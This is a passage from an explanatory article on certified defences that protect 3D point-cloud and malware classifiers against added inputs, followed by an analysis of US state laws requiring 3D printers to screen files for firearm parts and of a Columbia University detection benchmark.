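*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) removed that restriction. It draws k points at random from the cloud, classifies this sample, repeats the process 10,000 times and takes the most common label. If an attacker adds 30 points to a cloud of 2,048, about 79% of the samples contain no added point when k is 16, but only about 2% do when k is 256.

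The answer can't change after r additions as long as

C(n + r, k) / C(n, k) < 1 + p − q

Here n is the original number of points, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. The share of samples that vote for the winning label is at least p, and the share for the runner-up is at most q. The left side measures how much the added points increase the number of possible samples. Since p − q can't exceed 1, the guarantee can't hold once that number doubles. With n = 2,048 and k = 16, it can cover at most 90 added points.

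With those settings, PointGuard had a certified accuracy of 69.7% on ModelNet40 when the attacker could modify any 30 points. An undefended PointNet scored 0% against an actual attack of that size. Liu and colleagues estimate p and q from random samples, so a guarantee can be wrong, with a probability they set at 1 in 10,000.

### Giving each point to one group

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, replaced the random samples with fixed groups, which removes the element of chance:

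1. Write each point's coordinates as text and put the text through a hash function, which turns it into a large, random-looking number. Divide that number by m and use the remainder to assign the point to one of m groups.
2. Classify each group separately, ignoring any that are empty.
3. Count the labels and choose the most common one. If two labels tie, choose the category with the lower number in a fixed list.

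The same coordinates always produce the same hash, so a point's group doesn't depend on the other points in the cloud. An added point joins one group and leaves the other groups unchanged. Fixing PointGuard's random choices in advance wouldn't limit the effect in this way, because its samples overlap and, in the worst case, one added point could affect every sample.

To derive the limit, let M_y be the number of votes for the winning label and M_l the number for the runner-up. The most damaging addition switches one group from the winner to the runner-up. The winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, so the lead shrinks by two. After t additions, the winner still has at least M_y − t votes and the runner-up has at most M_l + t. The answer stays the same if

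M_y − t ≥ M_l + t + b

where b is 0 if the winning category comes first in the list, and so wins ties, and 1 if it doesn't. An added point could also land in an empty group and create a new vote, but that shrinks the lead by only one.

Modifying a point can do twice as much damage, because it removes the point from one group and puts it in another. If τ is the number of groups that one change can affect, the largest number of changes the proof covers is

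t = floor((M_y − M_l − b) / 2τ)

where "floor" means rounding down. For additions and deletions τ is 1, and for modifications it is 2.

Suppose m is 400, and 300 groups vote "bottle", 60 vote "vase" and the remaining 40 vote for other labels. If "bottle" comes before "vase" in the list, the proof covers (300 − 60) / 2 = 120 added points or (300 − 60) / 4 = 60 modified ones.

| Points added | Fewest votes for "bottle" | Most votes for "vase" | Worst possible answer |
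|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 60 | Bottle |
| 60 | 240 | 120 | Bottle |
| 119 | 181 | 179 | Bottle |
| 120 | 180 | 180 | Bottle, because it wins ties |
| 121 | 179 | 181 | Vase |

If "vase" came first in the list, the limits would be 119 and 59.

In this worst case, every point the attacker adds falls into a different "bottle" group. This is plausible because changing the last digit of a coordinate changes the hash, so an attacker could keep trying digits until the point fell into the right group. The proof already allows for this. Zhang and colleagues chose the hash function MD5 to make the groups similar in size, not to keep them secret. A simpler hash based on the average of the coordinates produced less even groups and lower certified accuracy.

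The assumption that one extra point always switches a group's vote is less realistic. Zhang and colleagues prove that nobody can raise the limit without assuming something about the classifier, because 121 well-placed points would fool at least one possible classifier. PointNet may be harder to fool than that classifier.

### How much PointCert certified

On ModelNet40, with 10,000 points per object and 400 groups, PointCert had a certified accuracy of 79% when an attacker could add, delete or modify any 50 points. PointGuard and randomised smoothing both had 0%.

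Under the formula, an object needs a lead of 200 votes (4 × 50) to withstand 50 modifications, which is also enough to withstand 100 additions alone. Certified accuracy is therefore 79% for 100 added points (1% of the cloud). Zhang and colleagues report that adding a single point could substantially reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy, though they let the attacker place that point at any distance from the object.

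PointGuard scored 0% because Zhang and colleagues set k to 256, which they chose so that the two defences would have similar accuracy on unattacked objects. With 10,000 points and that k, PointGuard's formula can't cover more than 26 changes, however accurate the classifier is, so its score for 50 changes had to be zero. When they tried smaller values of k, PointGuard could tolerate more changes, but its accuracy on unattacked objects was much lower than PointCert's. PointCert therefore gives a larger guarantee for the same loss of ordinary accuracy.

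That loss occurs because each group has only about 25 points, which are very few for recognising a bottle. Using fewer groups puts more points in each and raises ordinary accuracy, but it also limits how far the winning label can lead, because there are fewer votes. With 400 groups, accuracy on unaltered objects must be at least 79%, since the classifier labels every certified object correctly. PointNet normally scores 89.2%, so the loss is at most about 10 percentage points. Some of it may be due to the training, because Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on only half the usual objects.

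The classifier also has to learn from small groups of points. PointCert did best when Zhang and colleagues trained PointNet on groups instead of whole clouds, and worst when they used an ordinary PointNet on its own. Results were in between when they put a second network in front of the ordinary PointNet to fill in the missing parts of each group, which a company could do if it can't retrain its classifier. Classifying an object took about half a second at most.

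Zhang and colleagues also designed attacks specifically against these defences. At each step, their attack on PointCert adds the point that most increases the average error across the groups. PointCert was more accurate than PointGuard and randomised smoothing under all the attacks except deletion. When an attacker deletes thousands of points, PointCert's groups become very small, while PointGuard can still draw full-size samples.

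### Points are not pieces

Zhang and colleagues measure the size of a change from the original cloud P to the attacked cloud P′ as

max(number of points in P, number of points in P′) − number of points in both

A point counts as in both clouds only if its coordinates match exactly. For a pure addition, the formula gives the number of added points. The consequences for solid geometry below follow from this definition, not from experiments.

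Suppose 10,000 points represent the 30-centimetre bottle, whose surface area is about 855 square centimetres, and an attacker adds a ball 2.7 centimetres wide. How much this changes the classifier's input depends on how the ball gets into it.

| How the ball reaches the classifier | Original points still present | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker inserts 32 points into the cloud | 10,000 | 32 |
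| The software samples the ball as densely as the bottle and keeps the bottle's points | 10,000 | About 270 |
| The software draws 10,000 fresh points from the combined surface | Almost none | About 10,000 |
| The software keeps the bottle's points but shrinks everything by 1% | Almost none | About 10,270 |

With 400 groups, the proof can never cover more than 200 added points, even if every group votes for the same label. Only the first row is within that limit. The proof could also cover three clusters of 32 points, the number Xiang and colleagues used in their most successful cluster attack, if the object's top label had a large enough lead. It could not cover three solid balls of the same width, which would receive about 800 points.

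Sampling fewer points doesn't help if each group still needs about 25 points, because the number of groups shrinks in proportion to the cloud and the limit stays at 2% of its points. On the bottle, 2% of the surface is about 17 square centimetres, the surface area of a ball 2.3 centimetres wide. A drinking glass beside the bottle would far exceed that limit.

In the last two rows of the table, the bottle's own points have changed, so the theorem no longer applies. The classifier may still be right, because fresh points from a bottle also look like a bottle, and most groups may vote for it. But the proof can't rule out an error, and its limit doesn't indicate how likely one is.

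Scanners cause the same problem, because two scans of the same bottle rarely contain identical coordinates. The guarantee therefore fits an attacker who tampers with a finished point cloud better than one who changes a mesh file or a real object.

A developer could narrow this gap by keeping the file's original units and sampling points separately for each triangle, at a fixed density. Adding a separate piece to the file would then not change the bottle's points. But if the attacker merged the piece with the bottle, the merging software might divide the bottle's surface into different triangles, which would change the points again.

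### Newer proofs for shifted points

Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, present FreqCert, which covers a different kind of change. It links each point to its nearest neighbours and uses the links to separate the object's overall form (low frequencies) from its fine detail (high frequencies). It then builds overlapping groups of points with similar frequencies, classifies each group and takes a majority vote.

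FreqCert's guarantee holds if no point moves farther than a certain distance, even if all the points move at once, which would be 10,000 modifications under PointCert's count. But the proof pairs every original point with one in the attacked cloud, so it doesn't cover additions. Additions are also harder to cover because a new point can change which points are neighbours, and therefore how FreqCert groups the original ones.

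Other certified defences cover rotations and similar transformations, but Zhang and colleagues note that these don't apply to added points either. If an attacker adds a rod that causes the software to rescale the object, separate proofs for added points and for rescaling wouldn't automatically cover the combination.

Progress on proving classifiers safe against additions seems to have been slow. In its summary of earlier work, *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (2026) still gives PointGuard, from 2021, as its example of a certified defence for 3D classification.

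### An alarm that additions can't lower

PointCert has to limit the number of additions because no classifier that gives a single label can withstand unlimited additions in every category. Suppose a classifier always labeled a certain bottle "bottle" and a certain vase "vase", whatever anyone added to them. If someone added the vase to the bottle, the classifier would have to give both labels.

One way out is to ask a yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a bottle here?", and build the classifier so that adding something can never turn a yes into a no. Computer scientists call this kind of classifier monotone. In symbols, if x ≤ x′ means that no feature of x is higher than the same feature of x′, then

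x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

where f is the alarm score.

Spam filters face the same problem that monotone classifiers solve. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studied spammers who add words typical of legitimate email. The advertisement is still there, but the filter treats the added words as evidence that the email is legitimate, and they can outweigh the evidence that it is spam. But according to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Lowd and Meek found that adding random or common words didn't work against one common type of filter when the spammer had no feedback from it.

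*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) applied the monotone approach to detecting malicious software. Many features of a program are easy to change in only one direction. For example, an attacker can easily make a program import extra library functions, but removing one that the program uses may break it. The researchers dropped features that an attacker could change freely, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, and kept all or part of 8 of the original 13 feature categories. They then trained a classifier whose score could not fall when the remaining features increased.

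They trained and tested it on more than a million programs. It detected 62% of malware while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless programs. Its detection rate was about 13% lower than that of an ordinary classifier that used all the features. Microsoft, which credits them with the proposal, explains that an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade such a model, instead of adding clean ones.

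### When the features can fall

A monotone classifier keeps its guarantee only if additions can't lower the features it receives. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) gives histograms as an example of features that fail this condition. Even if an attacker can't remove any text from a program, adding text lowers the proportion of every character the new text doesn't contain.

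Their experiment compared 40 hand-picked features whose values are hard to lower with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features that includes histograms. They ran eight attacks on each classifier, using 200 malware samples it had detected. Detection quality is the chance that a malicious program scores higher than a harmless one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Classifier | Hand-picked: detection quality | Hand-picked: samples that no attack hid | EMBER: detection quality | EMBER: samples that no attack hid |
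|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

With the hand-picked features, no attack hid any sample from the monotone classifiers, but these classifiers were much worse at detection. With EMBER, they were easier to evade than the ordinary ones, so the monotone constraint didn't help when feature values could decrease. The ordinary neural network also resisted every attack when it used the hand-picked features. This is a test result, not a proof, but it suggests that the choice of features provided most of the protection.

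*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) uses an architecture much closer to PointNet. Its detector, MalSets, treats an Android app as an unordered set of features, such as the permissions it requests. A small network processes each feature separately, and max pooling combines the results. Adding features can't lower the pooled values, so the researchers only had to make the final layer monotone, which they did by allowing it no negative weights.

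When the detector used max pooling but had an unrestricted final layer, a white-box attacker who could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code hid 96.5% of the malware it had previously caught. None of the five attacks that Herzog and colleagues tried, including this one, hid any samples when the final layer was also monotone.

The restriction lowered accuracy on unaltered apps. The F1 score, which combines the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct, fell by about 20%, from 48.1% to 38.4%. Three other monotone detectors lost between 22.8% and 64.9% of their scores. But MalSets scored higher than the unrestricted version in two tests where the attacker altered every malware sample and analysts labelled some of the new apps each month to update the detectors. MalSets stayed at 38.4%, while the unrestricted version scored 36.7% and 30.3%.

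### A monotone bottle alarm

In the toy bottle-and-vase classifier, adding points can't lower the bottle score, 2f1, but it can raise the vase score, f1 + 2f2 + 2f3, above the bottle score. The choice between bottle and vase therefore isn't monotone.

Suppose a developer replaces that choice with a bottle alarm, which goes off whenever 2f1 is at least 1.5. The toy bottle scores 1.8, which sets it off. The added point that changed the answer to "vase" leaves f1 at 0.9, so the alarm still goes off, as it would after any number of further additions.

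The drawback is that the alarm doesn't use evidence that an object is something else. Suppose a real vase has the pooled features (0.8, 0.6, 0.3). The original classifier gives it a bottle score of 1.6 and a vase score of 2.6, and correctly labels it a vase. The alarm uses only the bottle score, so it goes off. Raising the threshold to 1.7 would prevent this false alarm, but the alarm would then miss any bottle with an f1 of 0.8.

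It also protects against only one kind of error, since someone can still trigger a false alarm by adding a bottle-like piece to a vase. Incer and colleagues accept the equivalent weakness because attackers have less reason to make harmless software look malicious.

A full PointNet could give the guarantee only if its final layer were replaced and its alignment networks removed. PointNet++ and DGCNN couldn't give it in their usual form, because additions can lower features that depend on neighbouring points.

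Resampling breaks the guarantee even for the toy alarm. The bottle's four points have f1 values of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.7. If adding to the mesh makes the software draw a new sample, and no new point lands where the 0.9 point was, the highest value might be 0.7. The score would then be 1.4 and the alarm would stay silent, although the whole bottle is still in the file.

Rescaling can have a larger effect. Suppose a long rod causes the software to shrink the bottle, so that f1 falls to 0.5, and the rod doesn't raise it again. The score drops to 1.0, well below the threshold. As with the histograms, adding geometry has lowered a feature that was supposed only to rise.

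To keep the guarantee, a developer would have to measure every object in fixed units, such as millimetres, and never resize or recentre it. The alarm could then search for a bottle at many positions and angles and use the highest score. If additions can't lower any of the scores, they can't lower the highest one either. But each extra position or angle is another chance for a harmless object to cause a false alarm, and the malware experiments don't show how many false alarms there would be with shapes.

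## What have tests of 3D-printing screening shown?

Some US states want every new 3D printer to include software that checks each design file before printing and refuses the job if it recognises a firearm or certain firearm parts. In the one detailed benchmark available, simple methods recognised known designs of one small part almost perfectly. But the benchmark is too small to show how often such software would block harmless objects, and it leaves out most of the parts the laws cover.

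### Why lawmakers want printers to check files

Guns sold by licensed US dealers have serial numbers, and buyers must pass a background check. Someone who makes a gun at home can avoid both. About a third of US states already ban or regulate homemade guns without serial numbers, according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026). Unlike those laws, the new ones regulate the equipment instead of the person using it.

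Police notified federal authorities of about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to a Justice Department report cited by ABC News. The report doesn't include a count of 3D-printed guns. New York City's police seized about 100 3D-printed firearms in 2019 and more than 600 in 2022, according to Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing*. Part of this increase may come from police getting better at recognising printed guns.

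The idea of automatic screening is older than these laws. In 2018, researchers published image datasets for training ordinary picture classifiers to recognise weapons among print jobs. Most newer proposals involve checking the 3D design itself.

### The laws in late 2026

New York and California have passed screening laws, but neither state yet requires printers to check files. Washington's legislature considered a similar requirement and didn't pass it.

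New York's governor signed the first of these laws on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget, as LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026) records. Under the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), a printer would have to refuse every job until an algorithm had checked the file and found that it wouldn't produce a firearm or an illegal firearm part. The rule also covers machines that carve objects from a block of material. Several steps come first:

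1. Within 90 days of the law taking effect, state agencies and the State University of New York convene a working group of experts.
2. Within a year of convening, the group recommends minimum standards or reports that the requirement isn't technologically feasible.
3. If the group considers it feasible, the state's Division of Criminal Justice Services has nine months to issue rules.
4. One year after the rules, the ban on selling printers without the technology begins.

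If the 90 days ran from the signing and every step took all the time allowed, the ban would begin in late May 2029. If the group reports that screening isn't feasible, the state doesn't have to issue rules unless the group later changes its view. The sales ban in the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) exempts buyers who hold both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, if the attorney general approves the purchase.

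California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2047 on 26 September 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), makes the sales ban depend on ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards. From July 2027, California's Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that the technology is feasible, the department has 24 months to publish its own requirements. The ban begins a year after that.

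If a suitable standard existed at the first check and the department took the full 24 months, the ban would begin around July 2030. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking. The ban may therefore never take effect, as *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) points out.

The June version of the bill was stricter. It would have required the department to publish performance standards itself and keep a list of printers whose manufacturers attested that they complied, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). Legislators later removed the compulsory list and civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

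Washington's House Bill 2321 would have required printers to screen files from July 2027, but BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026) lists it as dead on 12 March 2026. The governor signed a separate bill, House Bill 2320, on 24 March. That law targets the making of untraceable guns and the digital blueprints for them, as The Seattle Medium's *Gov. Ferguson Signs Bill Targeting 3D-Printed ‘Ghost Guns’* (2026) explains, though *Washington* (2026), from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, calls it a "3D-printing ban". Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls* finds no notable effect on normal use of 3D printers.

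### The Columbia benchmark

New York and California have both made their bans conditional on feasibility, and Columbia University researchers built a benchmark to try to show that screening is feasible. They collected 28 designs for a small part that makes a semi-automatic pistol fire automatically, then used software to produce many variants of each file that were still printable. In some, the part faced a different way, or different triangles described the same surface.

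This gave them about 9,200 device shapes, an average of roughly 330 per design. They also had 4,400 harmless shapes from scans of everyday objects and from mechanical parts. They held back about 4,000 device shapes and 1,000 harmless ones for testing and trained on the rest.

They compared four detectors:

- File hashing converts a file into a short digital fingerprint and looks for the same fingerprint in a list of known files. Only an exact copy matches.
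- A geometric signature describes a shape by the way its surface would vibrate, much as a bell has its own set of tones.
- PointNet, the network that keeps the largest value of each feature across all points, classifies a point cloud sampled from the surface.
- A view-based network classifies pictures of the object from many directions.

The geometric signature involves no machine learning. It uses the solutions of an equation for vibrating surfaces:

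Δφ = −λφ

Here φ is the pattern of a vibration across the surface, and Δ measures how φ at each point compares with its surroundings. Only certain values of λ are possible, and each corresponds to one tone. A string of length L, fixed at both ends, is the simplest case. Its values are

λₖ = (kπ / L)², for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Doubling the length divides every value by four but keeps them in the ratio 1 : 4 : 9. For a bottle, the values depend on distances along its surface. Turning or moving the bottle doesn't change them, and resizing it doesn't change their ratios.

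| Detector | AUC | Time per file |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric signature | 1.0000 | 107 milliseconds |
| Rendered views | 0.9989 | 119 milliseconds |
| PointNet | 0.9938 | 46 milliseconds |
| File hashing | 0.50 | 1 millisecond |

All four detectors are fast enough to run when someone uploads or prepares a file. Surprisingly, a fixed measurement did better than two neural networks, whereas learned features did better when Wu and colleagues compared features on ModelNet40. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. An object classifier must recognise chairs unlike any it has seen, but these detectors only had to recognise 28 known designs.

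### What an AUC of 1.0000 means

AUC stands for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen device gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless object, with ties counting as half.

Suppose a bottle detector gives three bottles scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and gives a vase 0.7 and a chair 0.2. The bottle scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a bottle and a non-bottle, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The exception is the 0.4 bottle paired with the vase.

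The Columbia test has about 4,000 × 1,000 = 4 million such pairs. The signature's unrounded AUC is 0.99999809, so it put about eight pairs in the wrong order. The rendered views, with an AUC of 0.9989, got about 4,400 pairs wrong, and PointNet, with an AUC of 0.9938, got about 25,000 wrong.

A printer must either accept or refuse each job, so somebody has to choose a score above which it refuses. AUC doesn't depend on that choice, and detectors with the same AUC can behave quite differently at the chosen threshold. For example, a detector could have an AUC of 0.9938 because 0.62% of harmless files score higher than every device. Any threshold that caught a device would then also block at least 62 of every 10,000 harmless files. Another detector could have the same AUC because 0.62% of devices score lower than every harmless file. A suitable threshold would then miss those devices but cause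 no false alarms.

File hashing's score of 0.50 can also mislead. It is the score of a coin flip, but hashing doesn't raise alarms at random. Every file that isn't on the list gets the same score, so device files and harmless files are mostly tied. If a share s of the device files are exact copies of listed ones, and no harmless file matches, then

AUC = s + (1 − s) / 2 = (1 + s) / 2

The result is 0.50 when there are no exact copies and 0.75 when half the files are exact copies. The score is low because the test consists almost entirely of variants. Hashing would do better where people often print known files exactly as they downloaded them, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often they do.

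### How much zero false alarms can prove

The geometric signature raised no false alarms on the 1,000 harmless files at the threshold the researchers used. They want a false-alarm rate below 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, for deployment, but a test of 1,000 files is too small to show that a detector meets this goal.

If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of testing n independent files without a false alarm is

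(1 − p)ⁿ

If the rate were 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 clean results would be 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. The Columbia result therefore rules out rates above about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower ones. That limit is 30 times the goal. It is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of results, so larger tests would lower it as follows.

| Harmless files tested without a false alarm | Highest false-alarm rate still plausible |
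|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

Columbia University researchers acknowledge that guaranteeing their target rates would take datasets 10 to 100 times as large. Ten times as many harmless test files would still be too few, because the goal requires about 30,000 with no false alarms, or about 47,000 with one.

The difference matters because nearly all print jobs are harmless. In a million harmless jobs, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 wrongful refusals, and a rate of 0.01% would mean 100. If people also tried to print ten real devices, a number invented for illustration, even a detector that met the 0.01% goal and caught all ten would be wrong in 100 of its 110 alarms. The true rate could be far below 0.3%, since a test with no false alarms sets only an upper limit.

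This arithmetic also depends on the test files resembling what people print. A household that prints vases and toys may have a different false-alarm rate from a workshop that prints brackets and tubes. The researchers did include mechanical parts, which makes the test harder and more useful. But they don't report how many separate objects the 1,000 harmless shapes came from. If some are variants of the same object, the 1,000 shapes provide less evidence than 1,000 different objects would.

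### Thousands of variants from 28 designs

The signature missed two of the roughly 4,000 device shapes, or 0.05%, which is within the researchers' goal of missing fewer than 0.1%. If the 4,000 shapes were independent cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about 0.16% at 95% confidence, so the test would not quite prove that the signature meets the goal.

They aren't independent, because they are all variants of the same 28 designs. Someone who photographs 28 bottles from 143 angles each has about 4,000 pictures, but those pictures can't show how a classifier would do on 4,000 different bottles. Statisticians estimate how many independent cases such a collection is worth with the formula

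effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of cases, m is the number per design, and ρ is the similarity of results within a design. If ρ is 0, each variant counts as a separate case and the effective number is 4,000. If ρ is 0.1, it drops to about 260. If ρ is 1, meaning a detector gets all the variants of a design right or all of them wrong, the effective number is 28. The researchers don't report ρ, or whether the two misses came from the same design.

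No calculation of this kind extends the results to new designs, because the detectors learned from a catalogue of known ones. The researchers state that a design absent from the catalogue would go undetected. They suggest that recognising new designs would require judging whether a shape could work as a device rather than whether it resembles a known one, which none of the four detectors does.

No single type of modification that the researchers tested lowered the accuracy of the geometric signature or either neural network below about 99%. This is good evidence that the detectors withstand those types, but it doesn't show how they would handle others. The researchers also chose the modifications in advance, which is a weaker test than an adaptive attack designed around a particular detector.

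The benchmark differs from the laws in two other ways. New York's definition covers firearms, unfinished frames and other major components as well as conversion parts, but the benchmark includes only one kind of conversion part. The researchers see no reason the same methods would perform differently on other parts, but they haven't tested this. They also assumed that the detector would receive the complete 3D model, as it would in a slicer, the program that converts a model into instructions for a printer. They describe this as the easiest stage to check a file. Both states' laws would require the printer itself to refuse the job, and printers normally receive the instructions, not the model.

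Other researchers can use the published code but not the device files, which are private for good reason. New York's statute may help, because it lets the state build a protected library of firearm files and scans of seized guns and share it with printer manufacturers and qualified experts. California's law protects people from civil liability if they share such files solely to develop or test blocking technology.

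### Does a shape reveal its purpose?

Critics doubt that any program can do what the laws require. 3D Printing Industry's *Adafruit Warns of Flaws in the New Firearm Screening Bills* reports that Adafruit, an open-source hardware company, called the New York and Washington proposals technically flawed. Phillip Torrone of Adafruit argues that an algorithm would have to recognise every possible firearm component without flagging pipes, tubes, blocks, brackets or gears with similar geometry. Gizmodo's *Adafruit Warns New Ghost Gun Laws Could Have Unintended Consequences* quotes him predicting enormous numbers of errors. Geometry doesn't determine use, since the same plain tube could be part of a lamp, a telescope or a sink.

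Michael Weinberg, a board member of the Open Source Hardware Association, has made related objections for more than a decade. According to 3D Printing Industry's *3D Printer Gun Screening Laws Tested by Technical and Enforcement Doubts*, he doesn't oppose gun control but thinks screening requirements overlook technical realities. He also questioned whether 3D printing was a new threat, since hobbyists already used other computer-controlled machines. New York's law also covers machines that carve, which partly addresses that last point.

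Critics also object that matching files against a list is fragile. The strength of each objection depends on what the software is meant to do.

| Task | "Shape doesn't reveal purpose" | "Matching is fragile" |
|---|---|---|
| Find exact copies of known files | Weak, because people have already identified the listed files | Strong, because nothing but an exact copy matches |
| Recognise known shapes | Moderate, because a harmless part might resemble a listed one | Weak for the changes that Columbia tested, unknown for others |
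| Judge unfamiliar shapes | Strong, because the software must infer what the object is for | Doesn't apply, because there is no list to match |

The Columbia results are good evidence that software can recognise a known part after a routine change to its file. They don't resolve Torrone's objection, which concerns every possible component, including ones nobody has catalogued.

It is somewhat unclear which task the laws require. New York defines the detection algorithm as one that determines whether a file can be used to produce a firearm or an illegal part, and the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026) used nearly the same words. Read literally, that includes unfamiliar designs. But ABC News describes the planned technology as comparing each design with a digital library and rejecting those that are similar, which is much closer to what Columbia tested. New York's working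 group could settle the question by setting standards only for known designs, which would make the requirement easier to meet but leave new designs outside it.

### Would imperfect screening still help?

Supporters argue that screening would help even if it didn't stop everyone. Someone acting on impulse might give up after a refusal, and anyone who continued would need more time or skill. Washington's failed bill stated that an algorithm needn't have a perfect success rate to be useful, according to Fabbaloo's *Washington Bill Would Require Weapon-Blocking Software in 3D Printers*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's bill, describes screening as a way to stop 3D-printed weapons "at the source". Her bill's supporters included police chiefs, doctors and teachers, according to *Leading the Way* by Everytown, a group that campaigns against gun violence.

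Opponents reply that screening would least affect the people it most needs to stop. The security researcher Bruce Schneier sympathizes with the policy goals but expects the method to fail. In *3D Printer Surveillance*, Schneier (2026) compares it to digital rights management, the software companies use to stop people copying films and music. Both try to prevent a general-purpose machine from doing one particular thing.

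The printing industry is divided over whether screening will work. Bill Decker, executive chairman of the Association of 3D Printing, told the Associated Press that his association supports the New York and California legislation but that "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to find other ways to print guns, and he expects stricter screening to block more harmless objects. Julian Chultarsky, of the geometric-search company Physna, also told the AP that the technology is mature and ready to use. His company develops such technology and would gain if screening were required.

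Detection tests can't settle this part of the dispute. Columbia measured whether software recognises a file, not what people do after a printer refuses to print it. To estimate the benefit, researchers would need to know how many people try to print known designs, how many would give up if blocked, and how many would get a gun some other way. The federal figures don't help, because they don't separate printed guns from other homemade ones. The drawbacks are also uncertain. They depend on the false-alarm rate, which the benchmark shows only to be below about 0.3%, and on how people feel about a printer that inspects everything they make.
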